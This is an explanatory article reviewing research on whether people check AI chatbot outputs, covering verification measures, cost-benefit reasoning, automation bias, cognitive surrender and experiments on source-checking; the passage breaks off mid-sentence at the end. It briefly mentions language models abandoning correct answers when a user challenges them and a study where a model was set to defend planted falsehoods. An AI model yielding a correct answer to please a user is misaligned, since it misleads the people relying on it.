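# Do people check AI outputs when they have the means to?

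## What counts as checking, and how it is measured

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer questions, write computer code and draft documents, and some of the output is wrong. The errors can be hard to spot because large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write false statements as fluently as true ones. Many of these products now come with some means of checking, such as links beside a chatbot's answer, though people may not use them. Programmers can also run AI-written code through a test suite, a set of small programs that check the code for failures, and lawyers can look up a case in a public database before citing it.

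*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes an everyday case in which a customer could have checked a chatbot's answer by following a link. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.) According to the answer, a traveller could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied for the reduction, and had to go to the tribunal to get money back. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, but there was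 no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule on late applications. The decision does not establish whether Moffatt opened the link.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on how people handle plausible but false AI answers, distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources. Attempted verification is distinct from successful verification, because a user can check a response and still miss the error in it. Reliance is whether the response affects what the user decides. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a comparison of tools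 that help people judge AI answers, also distinguishes reliance from trust, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour.

Doubting an answer, checking it and rejecting it do not have to occur in order, or together. A user may doubt an answer but use it anyway because the deadline is in ten minutes. Another may reject a good answer without looking anything up. In programming, studies disagree about whether attempted checks succeed. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one earlier study in which inspecting data by eye worked as a check and another in which it left people overconfident in incorrect results.

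Blanchard and colleagues describe two routes to skepticism. Something in the output may look off, or the user may know that this type of content, such as citations or medical advice, is error-prone however the particular answer looks. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), one wrong AI answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation below it put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million. A reader who does the division gets about half and knows that something is wrong without opening a link. That reader has become skeptical by the first route but has not yet verified anything, because checking means comparing the output with something outside it.

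The same experiment shows why a correct final answer is poor evidence that anyone checked. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with an AI response that was wrong half the time. When the response was wrong and came with neither an explanation nor sources, 21.8% of final answers were still right. One participant explained, "my gut was my best answer." Another 29 wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer because it had no sources, which does not count as verifying it. Outside the laboratory, it is probably more common for people to be right because they accepted a correct AI answer without checking it. If a system is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers will be too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that high reliance with little verification may be a sign of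 overreliance even where the usual metrics suggest appropriate use.

### The means of checking

A check is more useful when the source consulted is more independent of the AI's output. The usual ways of checking vary considerably in how independent they are.

| Means | What the user compares the output with | What ties the comparison to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Official database | Records that a court, registry or similar body keeps | Very little, though a record can show that a case exists without showing that it supports the claim |
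| Test | What the code does when it runs | Little if a person wrote the tests from the requirements; a lot if the same AI system wrote both |
| Independent search | Pages that the user finds | The AI system may have drawn its error from the same pages |
| Linked source | A page, usually by someone else | The AI system selected the page |
| Second AI system | Another system's answer | The two may share training text and web sources |
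| Same system again | A further answer from the same model | Almost everything |

Links are sometimes a less independent check than they appear. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that AI citations can misrepresent the original source or refer to sources that do not exist. People can spot a broken or invented link by opening it, but they have to read a real page to find out that it does not support the claim.

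An independent search can turn up the same mistake the chatbot made. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) deliberately built this risk into their experiment in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked, for instance, which single man-eating animal is responsible for the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito. The researchers chose each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading one in search results, so a participant who searched in a hurry could find the same mistake and take it as confirmation. Search engines also now place AI-written summaries above their results, so a person who sets out to search may unintentionally consult a second AI system.

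The evidence for using a second AI system as a check is less clear than the table might suggest. Yazan and colleagues found that consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. This is a correlation, and people who open a second chatbot may differ in other ways from people who don't. But *To Believe or Not To Believe* cites an earlier study in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model supplied the supporting explanation.

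Going back to the same system is the weakest option, and it is debatable whether it counts as checking. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, found that repeatedly returning to the model's responses was associated with high overreliance. Some of their participants hesitated over a false statement, asked a follow-up question, and then accepted the statement anyway. Language models also sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, so a retraction is not much more informative than a repetition. At most, asking again can expose contradictory answers, which give the user a reason to look elsewhere.

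People also check AI outputs by asking other people. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the extra work users do to make AI usable, counts asking local experts as verification. How independent this check is depends on where the expert got the answer.

### What the measures record and what they miss

The weakest sign of checking that researchers have counted is resting the mouse on a citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants put ten questions of their own to a chatbot, which showed citations as small numerals. Resting the mouse on a numeral revealed a web address, and the researchers counted this as a check. It shows that a participant looked at where a claim supposedly came from, but not that they read the page. The rate of checking also depends on the denominator. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had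 citations (9.77%), but 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations (42.1%) checked at least once.

Clicks are a better measure of checking. Kim and colleagues recorded whether a participant opened at least one of the links under an answer. This counts someone who closes the page after two seconds, and leaves out someone who types the question into a search engine in another tab. Opening a source also doesn't mean that a participant verified the answer successfully. After participants had clicked on a source under a wrong answer, only 37.0% of their final answers were right, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. The click rate also differed by setting, at 63.8% in a companion study where participants spoke their thoughts aloud and 25.8% in the online experiment. Kim and colleagues caution that thinking aloud can itself change how people behave.

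Logging web addresses captures checks made outside the links a chatbot supplies. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded which page they had open while they answered the questions. They decided against asking after each question whether participants had used another source, because the repetition would tire them and some might not disclose what they had used. Among the visited pages that were not AI tools, only 1% were pages the chatbot had linked to, so a study that tracked only the supplied links would have missed nearly all of those visits. The extension could not record what anyone did within a page, and participants knew it was running and could view the log and delete entries.

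Companies that run chatbots can look for evidence of checking in users' conversations. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of scrutiny, such as fact-checking or questioning the model's reasoning, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, could observe 11 of the 24 behaviours in its framework this way. The conversations don't show whether a user compared an answer with what she already knew, ran the code or showed the draft to a colleague. Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations that produced code, documents or similar outputs, but Anthropic acknowledges that people may have tested those outputs elsewhere.

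Surveys can cover every kind of check, including mental ones, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Most of the 1,000 American AI users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed said that they verify AI responses at least some of the time, which could describe someone who checks every answer or someone who checked twice last year. *Alignment Debt* is a little more precise because it asks separately whether people verify at all and how many sources they consult. Older research on website credibility by Metzger and Flanagin also gives reason for caution about self-reports. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, people in that research generally said that they verified information from the web, but observation of their behaviour suggested otherwise.

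None of these measures reveals whether the output was wrong, so researchers plant errors in it. Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into a model's responses while 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, then looked for the misinformation in what the participants handed in. Because researchers know where the planted errors are, they can count how many got through, but the count alone reveals little about how. Liu and colleagues argue that outcomes cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", so they also logged clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting and switches to other windows. Planted errors are also usually far too frequent. Both Kim and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues made half of the AI answers wrong, and people may check differently when errors are rare.

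### Which outputs people check

Suppose that an AI system gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Its users check 20% of all answers, choosing without regard to whether they are right, and a check on a wrong answer finds the error 70% of the time. The number of errors caught is the number of wrong answers, times the share of those that users check, times the share of those checks that succeed:

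100 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 14

The other 86 errors get through. Now suppose that the users check wrong answers at a rate of 40%:

100 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 28

The second group catches twice as many errors, and it can do so with the same 200 checks as the first if 40 are on the wrong answers and 160 are spread over the 900 right ones (about 18% of them). Users who checked evenly would need 400 checks to catch the same 28 errors. If they checked an even 20% of outputs, they would catch only 20 errors, even if every check were perfect. The number of errors caught therefore depends at least as much on which outputs people check as on how many they check.

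Selective checking means checking wrong outputs more often than right ones. It requires people to be more skeptical of wrong outputs, which can't be assumed. When Kim and colleagues showed sources without an explanation, participants clicked on sources for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. This may be close to a worst case, because the questions were deliberately hard and the wrong answers seem to have looked more plausible than the right ones.

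Filling in the formula for real users requires studies in which researchers know which outputs are wrong and also observe checking, and there are few of these. Of the 18 studies tabulated in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, all examine reliance, 6 examine verification and 2 examine skepticism. Even for those 2, the table lists outcomes such as disagreement with the AI, decision accuracy and depth of search, from which readers still have to infer doubt. Blanchard and colleagues call final accuracy "only an indirect proxy" for skepticism and verification, and they find that most studies infer these earlier steps from a change in reliance. That inference is weak because if a warning label makes people follow fewer wrong answers, they may be checking more often, checking better, or distrusting everything and so rejecting right answers too.

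## Why people skip checks that cost little

A check can cost very little and still not be worth making, because most outputs are right and many errors do little harm. A simple model compares the average loss that a check would prevent with the cost of making it. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check in time, money or effort.

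The cost-benefit account of overreliance comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which describes overreliance as a strategic choice that people may make subconsciously. On this account, people put in effort when the likely benefit justifies it, and otherwise they take the AI's answer. For example, they rarely pick a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss. Earlier work had tended to treat overreliance as an unavoidable result of cognitive bias or misplaced trust.

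### Two worked cases

The inputs in both of these cases are illustrative, not measured. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which bus goes to the museum, and a wrong answer would waste 10 minutes. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a check would catch 80% of errors, then checking saves on average

0.05 × 0.80 × 10 minutes = 0.4 minutes

Skipping the check is reasonable because it takes more time than it saves. Each check takes 2 minutes, so checking every answer to 100 questions like this would take 200 minutes and save 40. Checking would save time overall only if the chatbot were wrong more than a quarter of the time, or if a mistake wasted more than 50 minutes.

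Now suppose that a lawyer has a chatbot's citation to a court case and is about to put it in a filing. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that don't exist, so let the loss be $10,000 and the chance of error 10%:

0.10 × 0.80 × $10,000 = $800

Looking up the case takes about three minutes, or $15 of the lawyer's time at $300 an hour, and the check is worth more than fifty times that.

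A lawyer who weighs costs and benefits and still skips the check must be badly wrong about at least one of the inputs. With the other three held fixed, skipping makes sense only if the lawyer believes that fewer than about 1 in 530 citations are wrong, that a check would catch less than 1.5% of errors, that a missed error would cost less than $187.50, or that the check costs more than $800. Probably no one overestimates the cost of three minutes of work that badly. A deadline makes that time more valuable, since a brief with 20 citations takes an hour to check and that hour may be the last one available. But at a 10% error rate, the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong is 88% if the errors are independent.

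The chance of error and the size of the loss are much easier to get wrong. A lawyer who has never heard that chatbots invent cases may put the chance of error near zero. Another may know this but assume that nobody will look. If the judge and the opposing side would notice only one fake citation in 100, the expected loss falls from $10,000 to $100, and the check costs more than it saves. A lawyer may also count only their own losses, when some of the damage falls on the client and the court. That lawyer hasn't misjudged anything, but other people would still want them to make the check.

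People can also misjudge the chance of error for a long time. Someone who accepts every answer unchecked will discover only the errors that cause visible trouble, and so may assume that the other answers were right.

### Evidence that effort and reward matter

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four options, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the route to it, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong, so they could check the suggestion by following the line. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions. They did not record checks directly, and a participant could also avoid a wrong suggestion by solving the maze without the AI.

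The results mostly fit the cost-benefit account. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route did not notably change overreliance on easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance on the hardest mazes (50-by-50 squares), where following a line saves the most work. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which takes more effort to follow, than when it was highlighted. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

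In a further experiment, 114 people worked on hard mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, which is fairly direct evidence that L affects reliance. However, everything needed to check the suggestions was already on the screen, which is not true of most AI outputs.

The maze results also help explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance on AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In the formula, a source lowers c, but a fluent explanation may lower only the reader's estimate of p.

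### Automation bias, rare errors and habituation

The rival explanations are mostly about attention. They imply that a person may skip a check without weighing whether to do it, or may check and still miss the error.

Research on automation bias and complacency predates chatbots. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, and complacency is a failure to monitor the system closely enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. According to the review, simple practice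 does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

Part of this fits the cost-benefit account, because a busy person has less attention to spare for each check. The finding on training is harder to reconcile with that account, because telling people that a system makes mistakes should make them expect more errors and so check more. If the review is right and the finding carries over to language models, a lawyer could know that chatbots invent cases and still not look up the cases one cites.

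Research on visual search suggests that even people who do check will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, that appears in only some trials. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials had a target and 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 trials, that means missing about 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

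Some obvious remedies have not worked well. Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together and forced searchers to respond more slowly, but neither helped. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of their seven changes raised detection. It inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. Rewards help somewhat, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often targets appeared affected performance more than reward did when the two conflicted. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

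Searching an image differs from reading a source, and participants in these studies could not skip the search. The findings are therefore evidence about d, but little evidence about whether people decide to check. If they carry over to reading sources, more reliable AI systems would lower p, which would in turn lower d, and both changes would weaken the case for checking. Even if d stayed the same, with only 1 citation in 1,000 wrong, the lawyer's check would be worth $8 and cost $15, so skipping it would be reasonable.

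Habituation is a simpler explanation. People respond less to something they have met many times without consequence. A programmer whose AI coding tool asks for permission before each action may read the first few requests carefully and click through the fiftieth without taking it in. Learning could produce similar behavior, since 49 harmless requests are also good evidence that the fiftieth is harmless. But a habituated person would miss an obviously dangerous request, while someone who had only lowered their estimate of p would still react to it if they read it.

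### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that people who use AI often adopt its answers as their own with little or no scrutiny, which they call cognitive surrender. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a specific task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps reasoning about the result. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors in following automated tools. Their larger theory treats AI as a third system of thinking beside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of Shaw and Nave's own university, presents this theory to managers.

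Their three experiments used versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone can test the tempting answer in a few seconds, so these problems are a good example of work that is easy to check.

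In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to give the right answer on some problems and a tempting wrong answer on others. These participants opened the chat on a little over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They got 71.0% of problems right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, compared with 45.8% for people without the chatbot. They were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

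The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. Some participants who "followed" the faulty answer may have worked on the problem and made the same mistake. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people. It is an average over all faulty problems, including those where participants never opened the chat, so the effect on people who did consult it was presumably larger. Neither figure shows whether the people who didn't check had considered doing so.

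In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after every problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave interpret this as persistent surrender, since people still accepted most of the wrong answers. But the rejection rate roughly doubled with a small reward and feedback, as the cost-benefit account would predict. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered.

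The two accounts overlap in other ways. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a system that usually does better than its user can be the best policy. Their result on confidence could also explain why someone who weighs costs and benefits would skip a worthwhile check, if using a chatbot makes that person too sure of the answer. Blanchard and colleagues say only that researchers have "posited" cognitive surrender, and they treat it as an open question whether people tend to accept unverified answers from organisations' AI advisors.

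### Skipping checks because others do

People also see how their colleagues use AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores what could follow from this by simulating 400 artificial agents. In each of 100 rounds, an agent faces a task and either solves it alone, accepts an AI answer unchecked, or verifies the answer. Agents tend to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. A correct answer is worth 1, and verification reduces the payoff by more when the task is harder. Agents then update their beliefs about the AI's quality. Verification gives them accurate information, while unchecked use gives a weaker and overly favourable signal.

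Biswas then made accepting unchecked answers more attractive to an agent when more of its neighbours had done so in the previous round. With a poor AI system and hard tasks, verification fell from 29% of choices without this social influence to 0.2% at its strongest setting, even though the AI system and the agents' abilities stayed the same.

Biswas compared three ways to restore checking, all starting from a moderate social pull. Regret in the table is the average payoff agents lose by not making the best available choice.

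| Condition | Share of choices that were verification | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use visible to neighbours | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| The same, with cheaper checking | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| The same, with the social pull cut to 60% of its strength | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| The same, with neighbours' checking also visible | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Making checks easier did little because agents still tended to skip them when their neighbours did. When checks were visible, each agent that checked made checking more attractive to its neighbours, so checking spread.

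These numbers come from a simulation, not from data about people. Biswas did not fit it to observed behaviour and calls the results qualitative and conditional. The comparison between the remedies also depends heavily on how strong each was set to be. Easier checking could improve the payoff from verifying by at most 0.15, while visible checking could improve it by as much as 1.0, the full value of a correct answer. At weaker settings, visible checking produced only a partial recovery. In Biswas's sensitivity analysis of the same difficult setting, the effort of verifying had the most influence on overreliance. The simulation shows that social pressure could defeat an attempt to make checking easier, but it gives no reason to expect that visible checking would work eight times as well in an office.

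### Predictions that experiments can test

If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, larger rewards for correct answers should make them check more, even without feedback on their answers. If they have stopped evaluating answers, larger rewards alone should increase checking much less, and feedback that exposes their mistakes should increase it more. Shaw and Nave's third experiment could not distinguish these explanations because it did not have separate groups for rewards and feedback.

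Making a check easier should also lead to more checking, but only if the effort falls below the expected benefit. If the museum visitor's check took one minute instead of two, it would still take longer than the 0.4 minutes it saves. So if an experiment adds a convenient link and clicks don't increase, that refutes the cost-benefit account only if the stakes were high enough to make clicking worthwhile. Researchers would learn more by testing several levels of effort to see whether checking rises sharply at some point. To test the cascade idea, they would also have to vary whether participants see other people checking.

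Under most of these accounts, people should check less as an AI system becomes more reliable, so a decline in checking doesn't show which account is right. The checks people still make are more informative. If people pay less attention when errors are rare, those checks should catch a smaller share of the errors. Researchers can see this only if they record attempted and successful checks separately. They could also tell some participants the true error rate. If participants who learn that errors are common still don't check more, that would be evidence for automation bias.

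The effect of repetition is the hardest to interpret, because people also learn about a system as they use it. Researchers can separate habituation from learning by telling participants the error rate at the start and keeping it constant. If checking still declines, then recovers when the prompt to check looks different, participants had probably stopped noticing the prompt.

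## Experiments that recorded whether participants checked

Yazan and colleagues showed 199 people AI answers that might be wrong and recorded where else they looked. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and then say which option the chatbot had chosen, so nearly everyone must have seen its answer. A button below the chatbot opened Google results for the question in a new tab, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot.

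Participants opened at least one outside page on about 62% of the questions. The averages below come from the figures for each question.

| What participants did | Share of questions | Share of participants who did it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Opened any outside page | 62% | 72% |
| Opened a page that was not an AI tool | 55% | 68% |
| Opened another AI tool or an AI search summary | 22% | 41% |
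| Sent the experiment's chatbot a message | 22% | 40% |
| Did any of these | 72% | 87% |

Yazan and colleagues say that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but that figure includes people who only asked the same chatbot again. The other figures include some very light checks, because a page of search results counted as a page. The median number of non-AI pages per question was one, so many participants may have read only the snippets on Google.

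Several features of the experiment probably raised the checking rate. The search button encouraged participants to check, and they knew that a browser extension was recording the pages they opened. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually diligent. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, and these people had presumably checked very little. But the extension would have missed anyone who looked things up in a separate browser window.

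### Checking in other experiments

Checking seems to have been rarer in a study of 12 undergraduates. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked the students to use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and to judge the accuracy of each answer. They gave no instructions about the answers' references, but recorded when a student rested the mouse on one or clicked it. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for resting the mouse and 12% for clicking. Students mostly rated their satisfaction with the systems above 4 out of 5, even where the references were poor.

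These rates look very low for people whose task was to judge accuracy, but they are hard to interpret. The main text doesn't say whether they are shares of answers or shares of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so a student who opened one reference under every answer would have a click rate of 100% as a share of answers but about 11% as a share of references. The mouse records also miss any independent searches, and 12 students are too few for a reliable comparison of nine systems.

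In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) watched 22 people answer four yes-or-no health questions, such as whether antioxidants help with female subfertility. Participants had a web search panel and a chatbot side by side on the screen. They explained their thinking aloud over Zoom, and the researchers coded the recordings for signs of verification, such as judging a source by its origin or looking for agreement between sources.

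Participants used only the chatbot in 17 of the 88 sessions. They tried to verify something in just one of these, when a participant asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim. The number is so low partly because the chatbot gave no sources, and the researchers counted anyone who checked its answer in the search panel as using both tools. A more informative figure is the share of all chatbot sessions in which participants also searched the web, which was 45 of 62 (73%). Even that overstates checking, because some people searched first and turned to the chatbot only when the results disappointed them. One participant, who had the search panel on the same screen, said of a chatbot answer, "Unfortunately, I can't verify whether it's correct", and decided to trust it completely.

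Liu and colleagues recorded far more detail about their 77 participants, but they report patterns of behaviour rather than a checking rate. They allowed 15 minutes for each task and chose tasks that were hard to finish in that time without the model. In the summary task, participants had the original article, so they could find any of the 11 planted errors without a search. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, but the model's summary said cells.

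Participants whose work contained fewer errors tended to read the task before they consulted the model. When planning a trip, they copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. Participants with more errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. These patterns come from clusters of participants who behaved similarly, and some clusters were very small. Copying a paragraph also doesn't prove that someone failed to check it. One cluster of nine people had doubts but raised them with the model, asking questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had instructed the model to defend its false answers, so asking it again could only produce more false reasons.

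People also seem to search less when an AI system gives them a direct answer. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) asked 90 online workers to make five choices, each between two cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One condition used an ordinary search engine, and the other used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early language model. The last choice always included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the AI tool tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

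Participants with the AI tool made fewer searches and finished faster. They chose about as well as the others when the tool was reliable, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. They could search up to ten times for each choice, but searching again meant asking the same system, so the number of searches doesn't measure independent checking. Yazan and colleagues cite two other experiments that come closer to measuring that. In one, people answering medical questions said they consulted outside sources less often when they had an AI system. In the other, people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google, but their choices were no worse.

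| Study | Participants | Pay | What the researchers recorded | Amount of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | 199 online participants | £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 a question | Pages open in the browser | An outside page on 62% of questions |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Not stated | Mouse movements and clicks on references | Click rates of about 12% at most |
| Mayerhofer and colleagues | 22 people, 9 of them students | Not stated | Screens and spoken thoughts | A web search in 45 of 62 sessions with the chatbot |
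| Liu and colleagues | 77 people from two universities | $25 for about 90 minutes | Clicks, typing, copying and changes of tab | No rate reported |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | 90 online workers | $4, with no bonus | Searches, time and choices | Fewer searches with the AI tool |

*To Believe or Not To Believe* can't show how often people open sources, because the researchers excluded cases where participants didn't open them. Participants judged AI answers about three articles, and one group could consult a PDF of each article. The researchers excluded any article whose PDF a participant in that group had not opened. They also replaced participants who lost two or more articles under this rule or similar rules for the other tools. These exclusions make sense for comparing how useful the tools are.

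### Some people always check and others never do

The 62% average in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues combines participants who behaved very differently. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a non-AI page on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. If every participant had decided independently on each question, with a 55% chance of opening a page, about 5 or 6 people would have opened one on all six questions and about 2 on none. Differences between the questions explained essentially none of the variation.

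In Yazan's experiment, participants were about as likely to open a non-AI page when the chatbot's answer was right as when it was wrong, and the same was true of visits to other AI tools. Whether an error was checked therefore depended mostly on who received it. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation between whether an answer was right and whether participants clicked on the supplied sources.

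The questions may partly explain this split. They were all obscure, and participants rated their familiarity with the topics at 1.7 to 2.3 out of 7 on average, so someone who checks only unfamiliar claims would have checked all six. People's behaviour varied more in the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, where the questions differed more. Participants used both tools in 59% and 73% of sessions on the two least familiar questions, compared with 36% on each of the other two. People who used only the chatbot were also more confident in their own answer before they started, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 7, compared with 2.2 for people who used both tools. Individuals still differed widely, with two participants showing some sign of verification on every question and five showing none.

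Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking that Yazan and colleagues measured. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other pages but more likely to send the experiment's chatbot another message. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." The researchers conclude that existing trust drives the decision to check. However, they measured trust after the six questions, and half of the chatbot's answers had been wrong. Someone who checked and found several errors could easily have come away trusting chatbots less, so low trust may have been a result of checking rather than its cause. The trust items were about AI chatbots in general, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

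Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did not predict checking, but it did predict right answers when the chatbot was wrong. People who know more about AI may therefore be better at judging what they find, even if they don't check more often. Consistent with this, Shaw and Nave found that people who followed faulty AI answers more often tended to trust AI more, enjoy effortful thinking less, and score lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Their experiments don't show whether these people also check outside sources less often.

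When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. However, only 54 participants opened non-AI pages on some questions but not others. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, since a person who checks only under certain conditions may find that all six questions meet them.

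### What the checks achieved

Participants were free to check the chatbot's answers, but they were still less accurate when it was wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct final answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This means that if half of participants would get a question right after a wrong chatbot answer, about 89% would get it right after a correct one. Participants who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate than the rest, whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

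This is less surprising because web searches often turn up the same wrong answers that the chatbot gave. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia. The chatbot said Venezuela, which Wikipedia's article on highly biodiverse countries also placed ahead of Colombia. Another question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Sources disagreed about whether an Estonian law from 2000 counts, and participants did worst on this question.

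These cases were chosen to be difficult, so they probably understate how well a web search works on ordinary errors. A reader who looks up an invented court case or a wrong opening time is much less likely to find a page that repeats the mistake. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that participants anchored on the chatbot's answer and stopped as soon as one source agreed with it. The researchers inferred this from the lack of any benefit, because they didn't record what participants read.

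The researchers are more optimistic about checking with other AI tools, because participants who used them were more accurate overall. But in their own analysis, visits to AI tools were clearly related to accuracy only when the chatbot was right, with no clear relation when it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, a second AI tool would mostly have reassured people about the answer, which can keep them from rejecting good answers but doesn't catch errors.

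The other reason comes from comparing each participant's results across questions. People who generally visited more AI tools were more accurate than people who visited fewer, but participants were no more accurate on the questions where they visited more AI tools than they usually did. If the visits themselves improved accuracy, one would expect some improvement on those questions. The result therefore suggests that people who consult several AI tools differ in some other way, such as skill in asking questions. It isn't conclusive, because many participants never visited an AI tool and contribute nothing to this comparison.

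Checking was no more successful in the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues. Across the 88 sessions, the correlation between using a verification tactic and ending with the right answer was 0.03, which is practically zero. Harder questions may have attracted more checking, which would hide some of its benefit. Still, on two of the four questions people did worse after searching and chatting than they had done by guessing:

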